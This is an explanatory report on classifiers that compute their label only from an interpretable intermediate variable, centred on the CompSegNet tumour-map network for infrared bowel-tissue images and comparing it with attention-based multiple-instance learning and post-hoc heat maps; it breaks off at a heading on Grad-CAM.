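# Classifiers that compute the label only from an interpretable intermediate variable

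## Two kinds of testable explanation for a classifier's label

A classifier is a function that takes a measurement, such as a microscope image of tissue, and returns a label, such as "cancerous" or "cancer-free". For images, the function is now usually a deep neural network, which contains millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the network on images that people have already labelled and adjusts the numbers until the outputs match those labels. A trained network often labels new images well, but nobody can tell from the numbers what in an image leads to which label. Some classifiers partly avoid this problem by first turning the input into something a person can read, such as a map of tumour tissue or a list of attributes, and then computing the label from that alone.

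The difficulty matters because a label can be right for a bad reason. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe a system for finding pneumonia in X-ray images from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise images from one emergency-room device, because the patients there had pneumonia more often. This raised its accuracy on those images, but the method fails at other clinics, which do not have that device.

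The label is supposed to describe a patient or a piece of tissue, which is the sample, but the network receives only the data, x, which are numbers an instrument takes from the sample. A pathologist who doubts a label can stain the sample, or cut out a region and sequence its DNA. Looking at the image again achieves much less. Boge and Mosig (2025) point out in *Put it to the Test* that an image contains no molecular evidence of the mutations that drive a tumour, and that some infrared images cannot be inspected by eye at all.

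### The definitions

Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models*, built their account of explanation on this difference between sample and data. They start from a classifier y = f(x) and extend it so that it returns something readable along with the label:

f(x) = (y, h)

The interpretable variable h belongs to a set I, called the interpretable space or I-space, which might contain all heat maps of a certain size or all possible lists of eight attribute scores. An explanation is a falsifiable hypothesis that connects h to the sample from which x came, such as "active pixels mark tumour". "Falsifiable" means that if the hypothesis is false, an experiment must be able to show it, as Ruhr-University Bochum's *How artificial intelligence can explain its decisions* (2022) explains.

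On this definition, the explanation is the testable hypothesis that somebody attaches to a heat map, not the heat map itself. Earlier definitions were different. One from 2018 by Montavon and colleagues, which Schuhmacher and colleagues cite for contrast, identified the explanation with the collection of interpretable features that contributed to a decision. An expert usually judges that kind of explanation by looking at whether the features are sensible. In the 2022 account, an experiment on the sample tests the explanation instead. People still have to understand the hypothesis, which the account assumes without argument.

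All this describes a general falsifiable explanation. The intermediary kind adds one restriction, that the label must come purely from h:

h = f(x), and then y = g(h)

In the restricted form, the first step, f, returns only the interpretable variable, and the second step, g, computes the label from that variable alone. The hypothesis that connects h to the sample then becomes a falsifiable intermediary explanation of the whole classifier g∘f. The tumour-detecting network in the same paper has this form. (Other papers often swap the letters, using g for the first step and f for the second.) In the lecture slides *Theory is Dead! Long Live Theory!*, Mosig (2023) glosses the I of I-space as interpretable, intermediate, induced and internal, but "intermediate" fits only the restricted form.

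The unrestricted form includes post-hoc explanations, which a separate algorithm computes after training without changing how the classifier assigns labels. The explanation is usually a heat map that gives each input pixel a number meant to express how relevant that pixel was to the label. If M is the trained model, f_M(x) its label and e(M, x) the heat map, then f(x) := (f_M(x), e(M, x)) gives a pair (y, h), as the general definition requires. (The 2022 paper also uses g for the heat map function, but this report uses e to distinguish it from the second step.) The heat map depends on the model, but removing it would not change any label.

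A close match between the map and the label doesn't show that the classifier computed the label from the map. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a method that explains the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is by leaving out features that count against it. In such a case, the map agrees with the label because the algorithm used the label to make the map.

### What follows when the label comes from h alone

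Schuhmacher and colleagues call intermediary explanations "much stronger" because the label can be derived from the interpretable variable, while a general explanation allows h to be unrelated to y.

Inputs with the same h must get the same label. If f(x₁) = f(x₂), then g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)), whatever else differs between the two images. The make of the scanner or the shade of the stain can influence the label only by altering h, where a reader has a chance of noticing. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, state a probabilistic version of this condition. With h for their set of concepts, it is

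MI(y; xⱼ | h) = 0 for every input feature xⱼ outside h,

where MI is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Once h is known, no pixel adds anything about the label. A fixed rule y = g(h) meets the condition automatically, since h then leaves no uncertainty about y to reduce.

Part of the gain is that there are fewer cases to check. Suppose a doctor wants to check that her own understanding of a classifier gives the same answers as the classifier. For black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, she would have to go through 2¹⁰⁰ cases, roughly 10³⁰. If the label depends only on three yes/no findings, there are only eight cases, because checking one image covers every other image with the same h.

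The effect of changing h on the label can also be computed. Anyone can remove a finding from h by hand, rerun g and see whether the label changes. With a general explanation, the same edit doesn't affect the label, because no later computation uses h. How easily a person can predict the result without running g depends on what g does. The effect of erasing half the active pixels is obvious if g adds them up, but if g is another deep network, one has to run it to find out.

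The most important consequence concerns what a label asserts. Take a classifier whose h is a map of the tissue, and two premises:

1. The map is active at a point exactly where the sample has tumour.
2. y = 1 exactly when the active share of the map exceeds a threshold t.

Together the two premises entail that y = 1 exactly when tumour makes up more than a share t of the sample. Premise 1 is a claim about tissue that an experiment can test, and premise 2 is a fact about the program that anyone with the code can read. The derivation states what must be true of the sample for "y = 1" to be true, whereas before it "y = 1" meant only that the image resembled, in some unspecified respect, images that people had labelled cancerous.

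No real map satisfies premise 1 perfectly, but a weaker conclusion still follows. If the active share of the map is always within ε of the true tumour share, a positive label means the tumour share is above t − ε, and a negative label means it is at most t + ε. A laboratory that measures ε can therefore work out what each label implies about the true tumour share.

A general explanation includes premise 1 but not premise 2. Even if the label was positive whenever the map was active in a thousand test images, nothing in the program enforces that regularity, and images from another hospital may break it. Suppose an experiment refutes premise 1 by showing that the active regions are merely bright, an alternative that Boge and Mosig take seriously in their 2025 paper. With an intermediary classifier, "y = 1" would then mean only that much of the image is bright, which is no reason for a doctor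 to operate. With a general explanation, the result would not undermine the label, because the label never rested on the map. For the same reason, confirming the hypothesis would not have supported the label. Schuhmacher and colleagues write that falsifying the hypothesis may invalidate the model, and they apply this to all falsifiable explanations. That seems too strong for the general form, where the experiment discredits only the map.

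"Refute" is also a stronger word than most experiments deserve. A map that agrees with a stain on most of the tissue but misses some of it is neither plainly true nor plainly false, and any cut-off for calling it false is arbitrary. Mosig, one of the 2022 authors, has since moved to a graded notion. With the philosopher Boge he recommends asking how well a hypothesis H explains a new result E compared with its rivals, using a measure of explanatory power that they take from the philosopher Schupbach:

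power(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

All probabilities are conditional on the earlier evidence. The measure runs from −1 to 1. If staining shows tumour cells under the active pixels, the tumour hypothesis scores close to 1, and the brightness hypothesis scores close to −1 because it would have explained a mismatch better. The argument about the two premises does not require strict falsification. The evidence can make premise 1 more or less probable, and where premise 2 holds, the reading of the label becomes more or less probable too.

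### A toy example

Suppose a classifier examines slides for three findings: crowded nuclei, misshapen glands and dividing cells. It reports them as h = (h₁, h₂, h₃), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The hypotheses are that each value matches what is on the slide, for example that h₁ = 1 exactly when the nuclei are crowded. This example, including its medical details, is invented.

Suppose first that the network computes the findings and the label as separate outputs, and that the label output responds to a faint line that the scanner in the cancer ward leaves on every image. For slide A, which comes from that ward, the network outputs (1, 1, 0) and "positive". For slide B, which comes from elsewhere, it outputs (1, 1, 0) and "negative". Both lists of findings are true of the tissue, and each of the three hypotheses would pass any laboratory test. But a doctor who reads "positive: crowded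 nuclei, misshapen glands" will wrongly take the findings as the grounds for the label. If a closer look showed that the glands on slide A were normal, the label would still be "positive", because the network did not use the glands to compute it.

Now keep the same findings but compute the label from them, with the rule "positive if at least two are present". In symbols, y = 1 if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ ≥ 2. Slides A and B both come out positive. The line on the image can still do harm, but only by causing a false finding, and a false finding is something a pathologist can catch. If she discovers that the glands on slide A are normal, the correct list is (1, 0, 0) and the label has to change. The rule also settles which mistakes matter:

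| Reported findings | Label | Single mistakes that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| none | negative | none |
| one | negative | overlooking either of the others |
| two | positive | wrongly reporting either of the two |
| all three | positive | none |

One can also calculate how often the label will be wrong. If each finding is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, tissue that really has two of the findings gets the correct label with probability 0.9² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.828. Tissue with all three gets it with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. One can only estimate the error rate of the separately computed label by counting its errors, and that count is weak evidence of the error rate at a hospital whose scanner leaves no line.

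### Placing the label inside h

The definition of the intermediary form has a loophole. The following objection does not come from the 2022 paper.

Any classifier with a merely general explanation, f(x) = (y, h), can be rewritten as two steps. The first returns h′ = (h, y), and the second reads off the last entry, so the label comes from h′ alone, as the definition requires. For slide A, the first step of the network with the scanner line would output (1, 1, 0, 1), where the last digit is the network's own label, and the second step would copy that digit. Inputs with the same h′ get the same label, and editing h′ changes the label in a known way, but the line on the image still affects the label exactly as much as before.

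A cruder trick is to set h = x. The first step then does nothing, the second step is the entire network, and every classifier counts as intermediary. Barbiero and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their definition of interpretability. They call a function interpretable for a user if translating its inputs into the user's terms and reasoning from there gives the same result as running the function and translating its output. They note that, in principle, any function meets this definition, given a suitable translation and a suitable user.

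The condition y = g(h) is therefore meaningful only if h is also restricted, so that every part of h used in the second step means something about the sample. Schuhmacher and colleagues impose only one constraint on the I-space, which is that it must connect to the hypothesis. This constraint has to apply to each part of h separately, because it is too weak if h only has to connect as a whole. The list (1, 1, 0, 1) would then satisfy it, since the first three digits connect to hypotheses about nuclei, glands and cells, even though the fourth digit, which alone determines the label, connects to nothing.

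Even then, someone could interpret the fourth digit as "this tissue is cancerous". That is a testable claim about the sample, but testing it just means checking the label. Boge and Mosig (2025) observe that the only testable claim an ordinary classifier's output provides is that it matches the known answer. An explanation should offer more to test. The restriction should therefore be that every part of h that the second step uses must correspond to a claim about the sample that people can test without comparing labels.

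The case h = x needs a different answer, because a pixel value does describe the tissue, for example how much infrared light it absorbed at that spot. In the 2022 paper, Schuhmacher and colleagues already want the hypothesis to predict the outcome of a secondary type of experiment on the sample, not the one that produced x. Raw pixel values predict only the result of repeating the same measurement. Even if they were accepted as a hypothesis, premise 2 would be the complete network, which nobody can state in a form that a reader could use.

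Barbiero and colleagues prove a theorem that comes close to this restriction. For an input with D features, checking a user's understanding takes fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if the label depends on the input through K < D variables that keep everything relevant to the label, and the label and each variable have sound translations into the user's terms. A translation is sound if every object that satisfies the original term also satisfies the translated one. The requirement K < D rules out h = x, and the requirement that each variable have a translation rules out a meaningless extra digit. A copy of the label still meets both requirements, because the label itself has a translation. The need for an independent test therefore has to come from the philosophy of explanation.

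This matters in practice because training can produce such a classifier without anyone intending it. Some systems consist of a selector, which picks a few features of the input, and a predictor, which sees only those features and computes the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, for classification without noise, the selector can classify the input itself and encode the label in its choice of features. With two classes, it might pick the top-left pixel for every cat and the top-right pixel for every dog. The predictor can then ignore what the pixel looks like and infer the label from its position. One feature is enough as long as there are no more classes than features, and a training objective that penalises long selections favours this solution. The system is formally intermediary because the predictor receives only the selected feature, but a person who studies the pixel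 for signs of a cat learns nothing.

For selectors there is at least an exact way to state what has gone wrong. According to *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), a selector is free of label leakage if

P(y | the selected values, and that the selector chose them) = P(y | the selected values).

Which features are chosen must reveal nothing beyond what the chosen features themselves reveal. Systems with named attributes have a similar problem, because their scores can hold information that the attribute names don't convey. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats this as a loss of interpretability, while *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it as compatible with useful partial explanations.

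### Faithful to the computation, accurate about the sample

People who call an explanation "faithful" may mean either of two things. An explanation is faithful to the computation if the label depends on the input only through the intermediate variable h. It is accurate about the sample if h is true of the tissue, the patient or the bird. Schuster and Boge (2025) treat something close to the first property as necessary for trust, since they hold that an explanation should reflect the processes on which the prediction depends.

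In the toy classifier, the explanation was accurate but unfaithful when the network computed its label from the scanner line and reported the findings correctly. It was faithful but inaccurate when the rule computed the label from the findings and one finding was false. An explanation in the intermediary form is faithful by construction, provided that no part of h works as a hidden channel. This form does not make the explanation more accurate, and only an experiment on the sample can establish accuracy. Correcting a faithful but inaccurate report also corrects the label, whereas an accurate but unfaithful report contains no error to correct.

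Measuring faithfulness does not measure accuracy either, and *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Let Y be the quantity to predict and X₂ a nuisance variable independent of Y. An instrument records X₂ and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the two readings to recover Y, so it gives them equal weight, and many popular attribution methods therefore mark X₂ as important. These methods pass the standard test of faithfulness, which is to remove a feature and see whether performance drops, because removing X₂ does reduce performance. But X₂ alone carries no information about Y. In a medical version, a disease is associated with high blood pressure and unrelated to age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the baseline. A doctor who sees age marked as important and concludes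 that the disease is more common in older people is wrong, even though the explanation is faithful to the model.

Haufe and colleagues extend the warning to models that count as interpretable because they are simple, and it also applies to intermediary classifiers. Suppose h consists of blood pressure and age, both entries are accurate, and the label depends on both. A list of weights would mislead the doctor here just as the heat map did. The complete rule, "positive if blood pressure is high for the patient's age", would not. Deriving what a label means requires all of premise 2, and a ranking of the parts of h by importance is not enough.

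General explanations are still useful, because people want explanations for more than one purpose. Boge and Mosig distinguish explaining a model from explaining the world, and they place the tumour map on the side of the model. It clarifies why the network gives a label but adds nothing to what biologists know about tumours. Their example of an explanation of the world comes from pharmacology and is post-hoc. Feldmann and colleagues trained classifiers to pick out compounds that act on two biological targets instead of one, then computed which atoms mattered to the predictions. In several compounds the highlighted atoms formed a caffeine structure. This suggested that caffeine as a component causes the double action, and an earlier laboratory study of a different set of caffeine derivatives supported that hypothesis. The explanation was useful for this purpose even though the classifiers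 did not compute their labels from the highlighted atoms. The intermediary form is stronger as an explanation of the label, but it has no built-in advantage as a source of hypotheses about nature.

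## Detecting tumours from a map of activation in infrared images

Schuhmacher and colleagues developed their definition using their own classifier, the comparative segmentation network (CompSegNet). It converts an infrared microscope image of a thin slice of bowel tissue into a map with one activation value per pixel, then computes the label "cancerous" or "cancer-free" from the map. The training labels gave each image's class but did not outline any tumours, so they did not specify where the map should be active. The explanatory hypothesis is that active pixels mark tumour and associated tissue changes.

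In its account for the general public, Ruhr-University Bochum misleadingly describes the map as an extra output alongside the label. If it were, the explanation would be only a general one.

### From the image to the map

The infrared microscope records 427 values per pixel, compared with three in an ordinary colour image. Each value measures how strongly the tissue absorbs light at one wavelength. Different molecules absorb different wavelengths, so the 427 values together give a rough chemical fingerprint of a spot about five micrometres wide. The microscope needs no dye and leaves the tissue unaltered, so a laboratory can still run other experiments on the same slice.

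The first step, f, is a U-Net, a neural network often used to outline structures in medical images. A U-Net shrinks the image in several stages, combining information from distant parts of it, then enlarges the result to the original size, adding back finer detail at each stage. CompSegNet processes patches of 256 by 256 pixels, about 1.1 millimetres across, and its last layer has one output for each of the 65,536 pixels. A sigmoid function converts the output for each pixel j to an activation h(j) between 0 and 1, and these activations form the map h.

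Tissue covers only part of a microscope slide, and the empty part should be ignored. A separate, simpler computation therefore produces a background mask B, with B(j) = 1 where there is tissue and B(j) = 0 elsewhere. For infrared images, it compares each pixel's absorption at a single wavelength with a cut-off that a standard algorithm derives from the whole image. The label depends on both h and B, so the interpretable variable is, strictly speaking, the pair (h, B). This does little harm to interpretability, since anyone can see where a slide has tissue.

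### From the map to the label

A pooling neuron averages the activation over the tissue:

m = (sum of h(j) over all pixels with B(j) = 1) / (number of pixels with B(j) = 1)

It then converts this mean into a score for "cancerous" with a function made of three straight pieces:

- σ(m) = m/α if m ≤ α
- σ(m) = 1 if α < m ≤ α + β
- σ(m) = (1 − m)/(1 − (α + β)) if m > α + β

Here α is the smallest share of tumour expected in a cancerous patch, and α + β is the largest. For the infrared images, Schuhmacher and colleagues set α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, so any mean activation between 0.05 and 0.95 gets the full score of 1. A mean of 0.03 gets a score of 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, and a mean of 0.97 gets (1 − 0.97)/(1 − 0.95) = 0.6. A mean of 0.30 gets 1.

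The falling piece is included for training, although more tumour should not make cancer less likely. If the score only rose with m, training would reward the network for activating every pixel of every cancerous patch. Such a map would only repeat the label 65,536 times, which is the loophole of placing the label inside h. The penalty on over-detection prevents this form of the loophole, but it assumes that patches consisting almost entirely of tumour are rare, because a correct map of such a patch gets a low score.

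### What training rewards

Training adjusts the network to minimise a loss with two parts:

L = L_class + λ · L_bgr

The class loss compares the score with the label. Apart from weights that correct for unequal numbers of patches, it is −log σ(m) for a cancerous patch and −log(1 − σ(m)) for a cancer-free one. The background loss is the average of −log(1 − h(j)) over pixels, a term that grows as pixel j becomes more active. The average covers only the pixels without tissue in a cancerous patch and all pixels in a cancer-free one.

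| Mean activation m | Score σ(m) | Class loss if cancerous | Class loss if cancer-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

The last row shows that the class loss isn't enough, because it would be zero for a cancer-free patch that is active everywhere. Only the background loss penalises such a patch. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that training with λ = 0 showed no sign of converging at any learning rate they tried, while λ = 0.33, 0.66 and 1 gave nearly the same training curves. The flat middle piece of σ probably explains this. A newly initialised network tends to produce activations around 0.5, where the score is 1 and small changes leave it at 1, so the class loss provides no gradient. The background loss first has to push the activation in cancer-free patches below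 0.05.

The exact values of α and β mattered much less. Across nine combinations, with α from 0.01 to 0.1 and α + β from 0.9 to 0.99, the best accuracy during training stayed between 97.2% and 99.2%.

Because of the flat piece, the class loss for a cancerous patch is zero once its mean activation reaches 0.05. Extending the activation over the rest of the tumour doesn't reduce the loss further, and neither does moving it onto the tumour from somewhere else. Since a U-Net combines information from across the patch, it could in principle detect cancer in one corner and activate pixels in another. This is unlikely, because a U-Net applies the same operations at every position, and activating pixels where the distinctive pattern lies is easier than carrying the information elsewhere. Schuhmacher and colleagues call such a built-in tendency an inductive bias. It doesn't guarantee that the activation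 in any particular map is on the tumour, so the location has to be tested separately.

### The data and the accuracy of the labels

The tissue came from ColoPredict Plus 2.0, a German registry of bowel cancer patients in which 188 centres participate. Schuhmacher and colleagues drew 100 cancer samples and 100 cancer-free samples at random. They used half of each group for training, a quarter for choosing the model and a quarter for the final test, and kept each patient's samples in one set. They also measured some samples again on a second microscope of the same type so the data would include differences between devices.

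After the infrared imaging, the laboratory stained the sections, and a pathologist used the stained images to choose the training regions. The regions from cancer samples contained at least 20% tumour-related tissue, and those from cancer-free samples covered varied healthy tissue. This yielded 1,295 training patches. Choosing regions took less work than outlining tumours, but more than copying the diagnosis from a patient's file, because somebody had to find tumour on each slide. The only other human judgement about location came when the researchers inspected the maps before settling on the final model.

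For a whole slide, the program moves a 256-pixel window across the image and keeps the higher activation where windows overlap. It counts a pixel as active if its activation exceeds 0.628, and it labels the slide cancerous if more than 5% of the pixels are active. This labelling doesn't use the falling piece of σ. In use, the second step is therefore the same rule as in the earlier derivation of what a label asserts, with the threshold t = 0.05.

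On the test slides the AUC was 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous slide scores higher than a randomly chosen cancer-free one. The rule found all the cancerous slides (100% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 98.2% of the cancer-free ones (the specificity), which corresponds to about one false alarm in 59 cancer-free measurements. The perfect sensitivity is limited evidence because it is based on only 25 cancer samples. A method that misses 11% of cancers would still catch all 25 about one time in twenty.

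### Staining the same tissue

To test where the activation lies, Schuhmacher and colleagues stained the test sections with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the standard dyes of pathology. Under these dyes tumour shows up as densely packed nuclei of a characteristic shape. A pathologist outlined the tumour-associated regions, and a program aligned the stained image with the infrared one. If A is the set of active pixels and T the set of outlined ones, the Dice score measures their overlap:

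Dice = 2 |A ∩ T| / (|A| + |T|)

The overlap score is 0 if the two areas don't overlap and 1 if they coincide. Over the 25 whole-slide images, it was 0.63 ± 0.18. In their 2021 preprint, Schuhmacher and colleagues had checked only three sections, all of which scored above 0.5.

The pathologist's outlines include connective tissue and immune cells around the tumour, as long as such tissue does not occur in cancer-free sections. This fits the training, which could only teach the network what distinguishes the two groups of samples. But it also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because an active pixel counts as a hit even if it lies on altered connective tissue with no tumour cells.

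CompSegNet's average Dice score of 0.63 is hard to judge without knowing how much of the tissue lies inside the outlines. If half of it does, a map that is active everywhere scores higher, at 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The location of the activation is better evidence, because the active area consistently fell inside the outlined one. With half the tissue outlined, about half of any randomly placed activation would have fallen outside. The map therefore seldom marks healthy tissue, but it leaves out much of the tumour-associated tissue.

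Schuhmacher and colleagues attribute the missing part at least partly to the outlines, because the special slides for infrared work give poorer stained images. Another possible reason is that the loss function stops rewarding additional activation at 5%.

The staining test is not completely independent of the training, because a pathologist had used the same kind of stain to choose the training regions. But it adds the position of the tumour within a slide, which the labels did not contain. Schuhmacher and colleagues also propose, but did not run, a sharper experiment in which a laboratory would cut out the active areas with a laser and sequence their DNA. If their hypothesis is right, these areas should have more mutations than the inactive ones.

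### Correct labels from incomplete maps

Almost all the labels were correct, although the maps left out more than half of the outlined tissue. If the active area lies entirely inside the outlines, a Dice score of 0.63 means that it covers 0.63/(2 − 0.63), or 46%, of the outlined tissue.

A map that covers 46% of the tumour-associated tissue reaches the 5% threshold for a positive label only when such tissue makes up about 11% of the slide. The same calculation gives 17% at one standard deviation below the average Dice score and 7% at one above. The classifier could therefore miss a small tumour. The test slides evidently contained enough tumour to avoid this, but a hospital that examined tiny biopsies could not count on that.

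The rule also ignores where the active pixels are. Suppose a slide is divided into 100 squares of tissue, 30 of them tumour, and the map is active on 14 of those 30. The Dice score is 28/44 = 0.64, the active share is 14%, and the slide is correctly labelled "cancerous". If all 14 active squares were on healthy tissue instead, the Dice score would be 0, but the active share and the label would be the same. Since both maps give the correct label, even an AUC of 1 would leave the tumour hypothesis largely untested.

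However, if a pathologist stains this slide and deletes the misplaced squares, the label changes to "cancer-free". The stain shows that the slide does contain tumour, so she learns that the original label was right by luck.

Gerwert, Schörner and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and label-free automated detection of microsatellite status in early colon cancer*, trained and tested CompSegNet on a larger dataset, with tissue from 629 patients. With the extra data, the AUC, sensitivity and specificity for whole slides all reached 1.0 on the 218 patients in the validation group. But the map was no closer to the outlines than before, with a Dice score of 0.5 on 25 randomly chosen samples.

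*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, points out that a heat map may overlap well with a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way the data were prepared, rather than because the model used the lesion as evidence. CompSegNet's label does depend on its activation map, since the program computes the label from the map, but the map itself may still match a tumour for such reasons. The U-Net that produces the map is as opaque as any other deep network, and the staining test shows where it activates pixels but not which of the 427 channels led it to do so.

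### Images of tissue that is already stained

Schuhmacher and colleagues also trained CompSegNet on ordinary H&E images, using a public collection of 100,000 patches from 86 slides. Staining can't serve as the test here, because the stained image is already the input x. A pathologist who outlines tumour on that image uses the same data as the network, so agreement between them shows only that they classify the image the same way. Both may be wrong about a harmless structure that looks like tumour under these dyes. An independent test would need a different experiment on the tissue, such as sequencing.

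The researchers measured the overlap anyway, on large regions from ten further slides. For comparison, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the same patches and explained its labels with layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method that distributes the output score backwards over the input pixels. CompSegNet's maps had an average Dice score of 0.66, and the relevance maps had 0.55. The preprint reported a smaller gap on three slides, 0.58 against 0.54.

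Here the maps tended to err in the opposite direction, with activation extending into healthy tissue in two of the three slides that the paper illustrates. In the third, it missed part of the tumour. The settings may be responsible. The researchers chose α = β = 0.4 for these images, so a cancerous patch had to be at least 40% active to get the full score, compared with 5% for the infrared images.

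CompSegNet also labelled patches slightly better than the ResNet-18. On 1,200 tumour patches and 1,200 others, its ROC curve, which plots the share of tumour patches found against the share of other patches wrongly flagged, lay above the other network's throughout. Computing the label only from the map did not visibly reduce accuracy, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this restriction because the two networks differ in their whole design. Isolating it would require training the same U-Net again, with the label computed from its inner layers instead of the map.

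### Labels from the scores of patches

Multiple-instance learning is a more common way to locate disease without outlines. A program cuts each slide into patches and treats the slide as a bag of patches. As *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* explains, a bag is positive if at least one of its patches is positive, and the diagnoses that hospitals have already reported can serve as training labels. Nobody has to pick out regions, as the pathologist did for CompSegNet, but the result is coarser because it locates disease by patch rather than by pixel. Schuhmacher and colleagues wanted pixel-level maps so that a laser could cut out the marked tissue precisely.

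They note that multiple-instance learning also yields an interpretable space, made up of patches. Whether this space supports an intermediary explanation depends on how the program computes the label from the patches. In the simplest design, a network gives each patch a score sₖ, and the slide is positive if the highest score exceeds a threshold. This design is intermediary because the label depends only on the list of scores. It also ties a positive label to a place more closely than CompSegNet does, because a pathologist can check the label's whole basis by examining one patch. Checking a negative label takes far longer, because the pathologist must confirm that every patch is free of tumour.

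Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, introduced a different design that many later systems have adopted. A network describes each patch by a list of numbers, its features vₖ, and computes a weight aₖ for each patch. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The program then averages the features with these weights,

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

and a further network computes the label from z. The heat map that accompanies the label shows the weights, which people call attention.

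The heat map does not determine the label. Suppose the attention weights depend on one feature of the patches, and the label is positive when the weighted average of a second feature is above zero. Slides A and B each have three patches, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. On slide A the second feature has the values 2, −1 and 0, so the average is 1.2 and the label is positive. On slide B the values are −2, 1 and 0, so the average is −1.2 and the label is negative. The two attention maps are identical but the labels differ, so the map is not an intermediate variable that determines the label, and it supports only a general explanation.

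The attention weights for a slide always add up to 1, whether or not the slide contains cancer. Ilse and colleagues also rescale the weights for display so that the highest becomes 1, which gives every slide a patch of maximum brightness. High attention can therefore mark tumour only on slides that contain tumour, and one has to know the label before reading the map.

Attention sometimes does mark tumour well on such slides. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on lymph nodes in which experts had marked the tumour patches. The design of Ilse and colleagues reached an AUC of 98.7 out of 100 for the slide labels, and its attention scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure of how well it picked out the tumour patches. TransMIL, which also lets patches influence one another's features, labelled the slides even better, with an AUC of 99.9, but its attention scored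 only 28.2, so, as with CompSegNet, accurate labels did not guarantee a good map.

Other work suggests that attention often fails to show which regions determine the label. According to *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025), patches with little attention can contribute substantially to a prediction because the later layers are nonlinear. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* tested attention-based models by altering patches of tissue and recomputing the labels. The attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the predictions, and the models could overlook small tumours.

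The follow-up study by Gerwert and colleagues aimed to detect microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair that occurs in 15–20% of colon cancers and affects which drugs help. CompSegNet first marks the cancerous areas, and a second network then classifies the infrared data from those areas, with an AUC of 0.90. The result for a slide is the average of the second network's scores for small subregions, so it follows from the map of those scores. The tumour map is not an intermediary explanation of this label, because two slides with the same tumour map can get different results. A laboratory could test the map of scores by cutting out high-scoring and low-scoring subregions and examining their DNA.

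In multiple-instance learning, unlike in the comparison with the ResNet-18, computing the label from an intermediate variable has sometimes reduced accuracy. Ilse and colleagues classified 61% of breast images correctly when they took the label from the highest patch score, and 75% when they used attention. For colon images, the figures were 84% and 90%. The datasets were small, with 58 breast images and 100 colon images. Part of the problem is that the highest score depends on a single patch, so the other patches contribute nothing to training.

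Additive multiple-instance learning avoids this by giving every patch a contribution and computing the label from the sum. The figures of Chraki and colleagues allow a comparison with the design of Ilse and colleagues:

| Task | Additive | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 93.7 ± 2.6 | 95.3 ± 1.7 |
| Lung cancer subtype | 94.6 ± 3.0 | 97.6 ± 1.0 |
| TP53 mutation in lung cancer | 73.3 ± 3.9 | 74.0 ± 4.3 |
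| Type of breast tissue | 38.3 ± 9.6 | 38.2 ± 4.1 |
| Metastasis in lymph nodes | 98.2 ± 1.4 | 98.7 ± 0.3 |

The figures are AUCs out of 100, except those for breast tissue, which are the average percentage correct per class. The additive design scored lower on four of the five tasks, by half a point to three points, and no gap exceeds the larger of the two standard deviations.

The gap was wider on an artificial task in which no single patch could determine the label. Each bag contained images of handwritten digits and was positive if it included two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. A 2, for example, is evidence for a positive label only if the bag also contains a 1 or a 3. The additive design reached an AUC of 81.0, the attention design 85.7 and TransMIL 94.6. Adding up separate contributions is poorly suited to such a rule. It is close to ideal for finding tumours, because each piece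 of tumour is evidence of cancer whatever the rest of the slide contains.

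## Tumour subtypes explained by heat maps made after training

Microsatellite instability changes a tumour's appearance enough for a network to detect it on ordinary stained slides, without infrared data. In *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning*, Niehues, Quirke and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect this instability and mutations in BRAF, a gene that helps to control cell growth. They explained the labels with heat maps made after training. A laboratory could test what these maps suggest about the tissue, but the classifiers don't compute their labels from the maps.

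### The classifiers and their accuracy

The training slides came from QUASAR, a British trial with 2,190 patients, and the external test slides came from DACHS, a German study with 2,448. The correct labels came from laboratory tests of the tumours' proteins or DNA.

The program cuts each slide into square tiles 256 micrometres wide. A network that other researchers had trained on 15 million pathology images converts each tile into 2,048 numbers, and a further layer reduces these to 256. The rest of the program follows the attention design of Ilse and colleagues, which computes the label from an attention-weighted average of the tiles' numbers.

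| AUC of a classifier that receives | Instability, QUASAR | Instability, DACHS | BRAF, QUASAR | BRAF, DACHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the slide | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| only age, sex and tumour location | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The BRAF classifier barely outperforms a model that receives no image, so its heat maps should be read with caution. The instability classifier does much better, but a doctor would still have reason to question individual labels. At a threshold meant to detect 95% of unstable tumours, it detected 90.5% of those in DACHS, and only about a third of its positive labels were correct, because the defect is uncommon.

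### How Grad-CAM makes a map

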